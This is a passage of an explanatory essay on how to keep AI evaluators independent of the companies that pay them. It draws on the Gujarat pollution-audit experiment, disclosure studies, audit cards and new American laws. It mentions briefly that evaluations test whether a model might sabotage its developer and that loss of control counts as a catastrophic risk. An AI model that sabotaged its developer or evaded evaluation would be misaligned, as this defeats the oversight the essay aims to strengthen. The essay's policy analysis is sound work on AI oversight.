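Back-checks in the comparison group showed that 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new arrangement reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator.

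Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the new arrangement did not work only by attracting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Even if the fee is generous, a plant can secretly pay the auditor extra unless someone checks the readings. Back-checks deter less if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor, and even a randomly assigned auditor will cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work.

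This is the strongest evidence that an assessor's honesty can depend on who hires it, but AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution measurements. An engineer can return to a factory ten days later, measure the same pollutants and expect similar numbers. In AI evaluation, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model might sabotage its developer, and even a benchmark score can change with the set-up, as o3's score on FrontierMath probably did. If a repeat of an AI evaluation gave a different answer, it would often be hard to tell whether the cause was bias or a difference in method.

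The law also required the Gujarat plants to submit to an audit, and the regulator could punish them for violations the auditors found. Most AI companies can still refuse an evaluation or ignore its findings.

### A fund that companies pay into but do not control

The closest proposal for AI is a pooled fund. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggested in Tech Policy Press that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimated that each top company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million. Two contributions at the upper end would together exceed what donors promised METR in six months of 2026.

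A fund like this would stop an individual company from rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract. But Koivula and Tlaie wanted the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, to start it, and companies that pay voluntarily can stop together if they dislike the results. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a milder version of this problem. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the Board, but the Board still relies on Meta for further funding.

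*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes compulsory fees to pay for evaluations. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund the government's review of their clinical trials, and publicly traded companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. Under the proposal, approved evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A fund administrator would choose among them and pay in stages. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

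Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This closely resembles Gujarat's back-checks, but the evaluators would earn nothing extra for accuracy, presumably because nobody can yet measure it reliably.

The Gujarat experiment didn't test a fund of this kind either. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the results can't show whether auditors would have been as honest if the plants had jointly supplied it. A pooled fund also wouldn't solve the problem of access, which METR still has even though it refuses company money.

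### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is easier than changing who pays. Evaluators with conflicts of interest reveal their ties, and readers decide how far to trust them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can leave readers worse off.

Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. In it, 147 students played either estimators or advisors. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisors could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value. Some advisors earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. The advisors who gained from high guesses had a conflict of interest and were split into two groups. In one of these groups, a bold note under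 the advice told the estimator how the advisor earned money.

| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of an estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure led advisors to raise their advice by another $4, while the gap between the advice and the estimates grew by less than $2.50. The average estimate in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset most students' tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisors earned more, though both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

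Cain suggests that advisors may have exaggerated more when their conflicts were disclosed because they expected estimators to discount the advice, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In a follow-up with 261 people and the sale prices of real houses, conflicted advisors suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Recipients discounted the disclosed advice noticeably, but not enough.

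Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some researchers think feedback, sanctions and professional norms prevent the harm in real life. They are sceptical of this view themselves, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, but also that it may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring in AI evaluation, where the client is often the company and the reader is someone else, because evaluators who compete for a company's business may have more reason to please it.

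Unlike an anonymous student, an AI evaluator has a reputation to protect, so it is unlikely to exaggerate as crudely. But readers face the same difficulty. For example, METR and Redwood admitted worrying about future invitations, and readers must decide how much to allow for that.

Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it before the work begins. The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath could have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's role. A donor can decline to fund an evaluator with too many ties to AI companies. Compulsory disclosure might also lead some evaluators to avoid conflicts they would be embarrassed to admit.

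### AEF-1 and audit cards

AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, deals with a company's control over the evaluation. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* summarises it, an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the findings. It must also be open about its methods.

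Several of the best-known assessments probably wouldn't meet these conditions. OpenAI set the scope of METR's gpt-oss review, and the Hugging Face investigators couldn't query the main model involved. Both assessments still produced useful findings, but a company that called either one a full independent evaluation would be overstating it.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition this year and lose its access the next. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* points out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to carry out an assessment. There seems to be no published count of how many evaluations comply.

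There is better evidence on what evaluators tell their readers. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of information to accompany every evaluation. Its authors would have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They would also report:

- who the auditors were, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result would become out of date
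- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the company or anyone else selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, giving 2 for a full account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The best report averaged 1.44. Seventeen reports gave no information on how auditors were selected and paid, and the other three gave only minimal information. Thirteen gave no information on access and resources.

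Many of the 20 reports were by companies on their own models, where readers can guess who paid the testers. But the reports by METR, Apollo and the government institutes also scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a team that didn't disclose its funding may still have done excellent work. The sample ends in February 2025, and METR has since published much fuller accounts of its terms, including the access it received for the Hugging Face investigation, so newer reports might score higher.

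An audit card would disclose that a company had chosen and paid its evaluator, but it would leave that arrangement in place. The coin-jar experiment gives reason to doubt that readers would adjust for it correctly.

### Shares, other business and cooling-off periods

Rules about personnel address ties that would remain even if funding changed. Stosz and colleagues recommend that people stay out of an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company. Apollo has a similar rule for its staff. Such a rule is easy to check but awkward for former AI company employees. Tech Policy Press explains that they usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed.

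Banning evaluators from selling other services to the companies they assess would protect them from a larger temptation. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in 2001. American law now bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes barring AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, and the evaluators' open letter of September 2026 makes a similar demand. Under such a ban, Accenture would probably have to end its partnership with Anthropic to keep evaluating Claude.

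The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would make a job at an AI company a less immediate reward for an evaluator who writes a favorable report. They would also give people who move from a company to an evaluator time to let go of old loyalties and grudges.

Such a rule could exclude well-qualified evaluators. A one-year cooling-off period would have kept METR's founder, Beth Barnes, out of its early test of GPT-4 because she had left OpenAI only months before. Few people knew as much as she did about testing for dangerous capabilities. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that the pool of qualified evaluators is still small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. Strict rules could leave some evaluations to people who are independent but can't tell when a company's explanation is wrong.

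Training more evaluators would ease this problem, but slowly. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends professional certificates and a practice from forensic science, in which test cases are mixed into examiners' ordinary work without being identified. For AI, someone could plant a known flaw in a model or a safety report and see whether the evaluators found it. Their findings could then be checked against a correct answer, which back-checks of AI evaluations usually lack.

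Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating evaluators so that none spends too many years with one company. But rotation may not be enough, since auditors in Gujarat still misreported pollution under a three-year limit on working with the same plant. A new auditor hired by the plant has as much reason to please it as the old one did.

### What the new American laws change

Voluntary safeguards have an obvious weakness, which is that a company can avoid a strict evaluator by having no evaluation at all. Three American measures deal with this in different ways:

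| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Enacted in September | Enacted in July | Introduced in Congress in July |
| Must companies have an evaluation? | No | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |
| Who decides which evaluators qualify? | The state's Government Operations Agency | No named body, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | The Department of Commerce |

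California's law lets an organisation earn official recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. This could help customers and insurers distinguish serious evaluators from consultancies that only market themselves well. But developers can still choose not to be evaluated. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Illinois requires developers to be audited, but according to the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the developer itself must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the law. The developer therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The requirement of financial independence should rule out an auditor with shares in the company or a large consulting contract, but it can hardly rule out the audit fee.

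The FRONTIER AI Act would add a federal licence, so companies could use only approved evaluators, but a licence alone would not stop them from choosing the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, many of which proved badly wrong when the housing market collapsed. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent AI companies from shopping around. Assigning the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would solve the problem more directly.

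*Key Institutional Considerations* compares eight American laws and bills by whom they cover and who approves evaluators, but not by who pays or who sees the results. Under its own proposal, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator's reading of the evidence, but the company couldn't suppress an unwelcome result.

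The paper also proposes a good way to deal with companies that withhold information. Before testing began, the evaluator would record its plan and the evidence it needed, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the evidence never arrived, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. No American law yet contains this whole system, and most of the bodies needed to run it don't exist.

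### Two objections to compulsory evaluation

Companies can try to capture the rules as well as the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes a draft bill that Anthropic presented to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic may sincerely think this is the right threshold, and a narrow law may be easier to pass. But even if an evaluator were entirely independent, most of the harm it found could lead to no official action under this law.

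The body that licenses evaluators can also come under political pressure. In 2025, the Commerce Department changed the mission of the American centre that would write standards under the FRONTIER AI Act. A separate federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would protect honest evaluators from vindictive companies, but it would also prevent people harmed by an evaluator's careless mistakes from suing. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. This would make poor work harder to hide, but companies would then have a reason to influence the nonprofit too.

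The other objection is that evaluation methods aren't ready. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors can rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit in Illinois in 2028 may therefore have to take some of the company's statements on trust. It may also go out of date quickly, since leading companies release a new model about every two months. If legislators require a fixed list of tests, companies could pass them all and still be dangerous.

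These are better reasons to write flexible laws than to wait. Gujarat's auditors had reliable instruments and standard procedures, but many of their reports were still false because they had no incentive to be accurate. Better methods for testing AI will not fix the same problem among AI auditors. A law could start with things auditors can already check, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and add harder questions as the methods improve.

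The table below lists the main safeguards, the kind of dependence each addresses, and how far anyone has tested it.

| Safeguard | Dependence it addresses | Tested or only proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | Fees and the hope of another contract | Tested as a package on pollution auditors, with large benefits; untested in AI |
| Pooled fund paid by AI companies | Fees from a single company | Only proposed |
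| Disclosure of conflicts | Hidden ties of any kind | Tested in laboratories, with mixed and sometimes harmful results |
| AEF-1 | Company control of access, scope and presentation | Published standard; effect untested |
| Audit cards | Undisclosed selection, payment and access | Only proposed; 17 of 20 reports lacked the information on selection and payment |
| Exclusion of shareholders | Personal financial gain | In use at Apollo; effect untested |
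| Ban on other business | Consulting and sales income | Law for American financial auditors; only proposed for AI |
| Cooling-off periods | Future jobs and old loyalties | Only proposed for AI |
| Rotation of evaluators | Long relationships with one company | Did not prevent false reports in Gujarat; only proposed for AI |
| Voluntary designation (SB 813) | Doubts about an evaluator's competence and ties | Enacted; effect untested |
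| Compulsory yearly audits (SB 315) | The company's power to refuse an audit | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| Compulsory assessments by licensed evaluators (FRONTIER AI Act) | The company's power to refuse, and unqualified evaluators | Only proposed |
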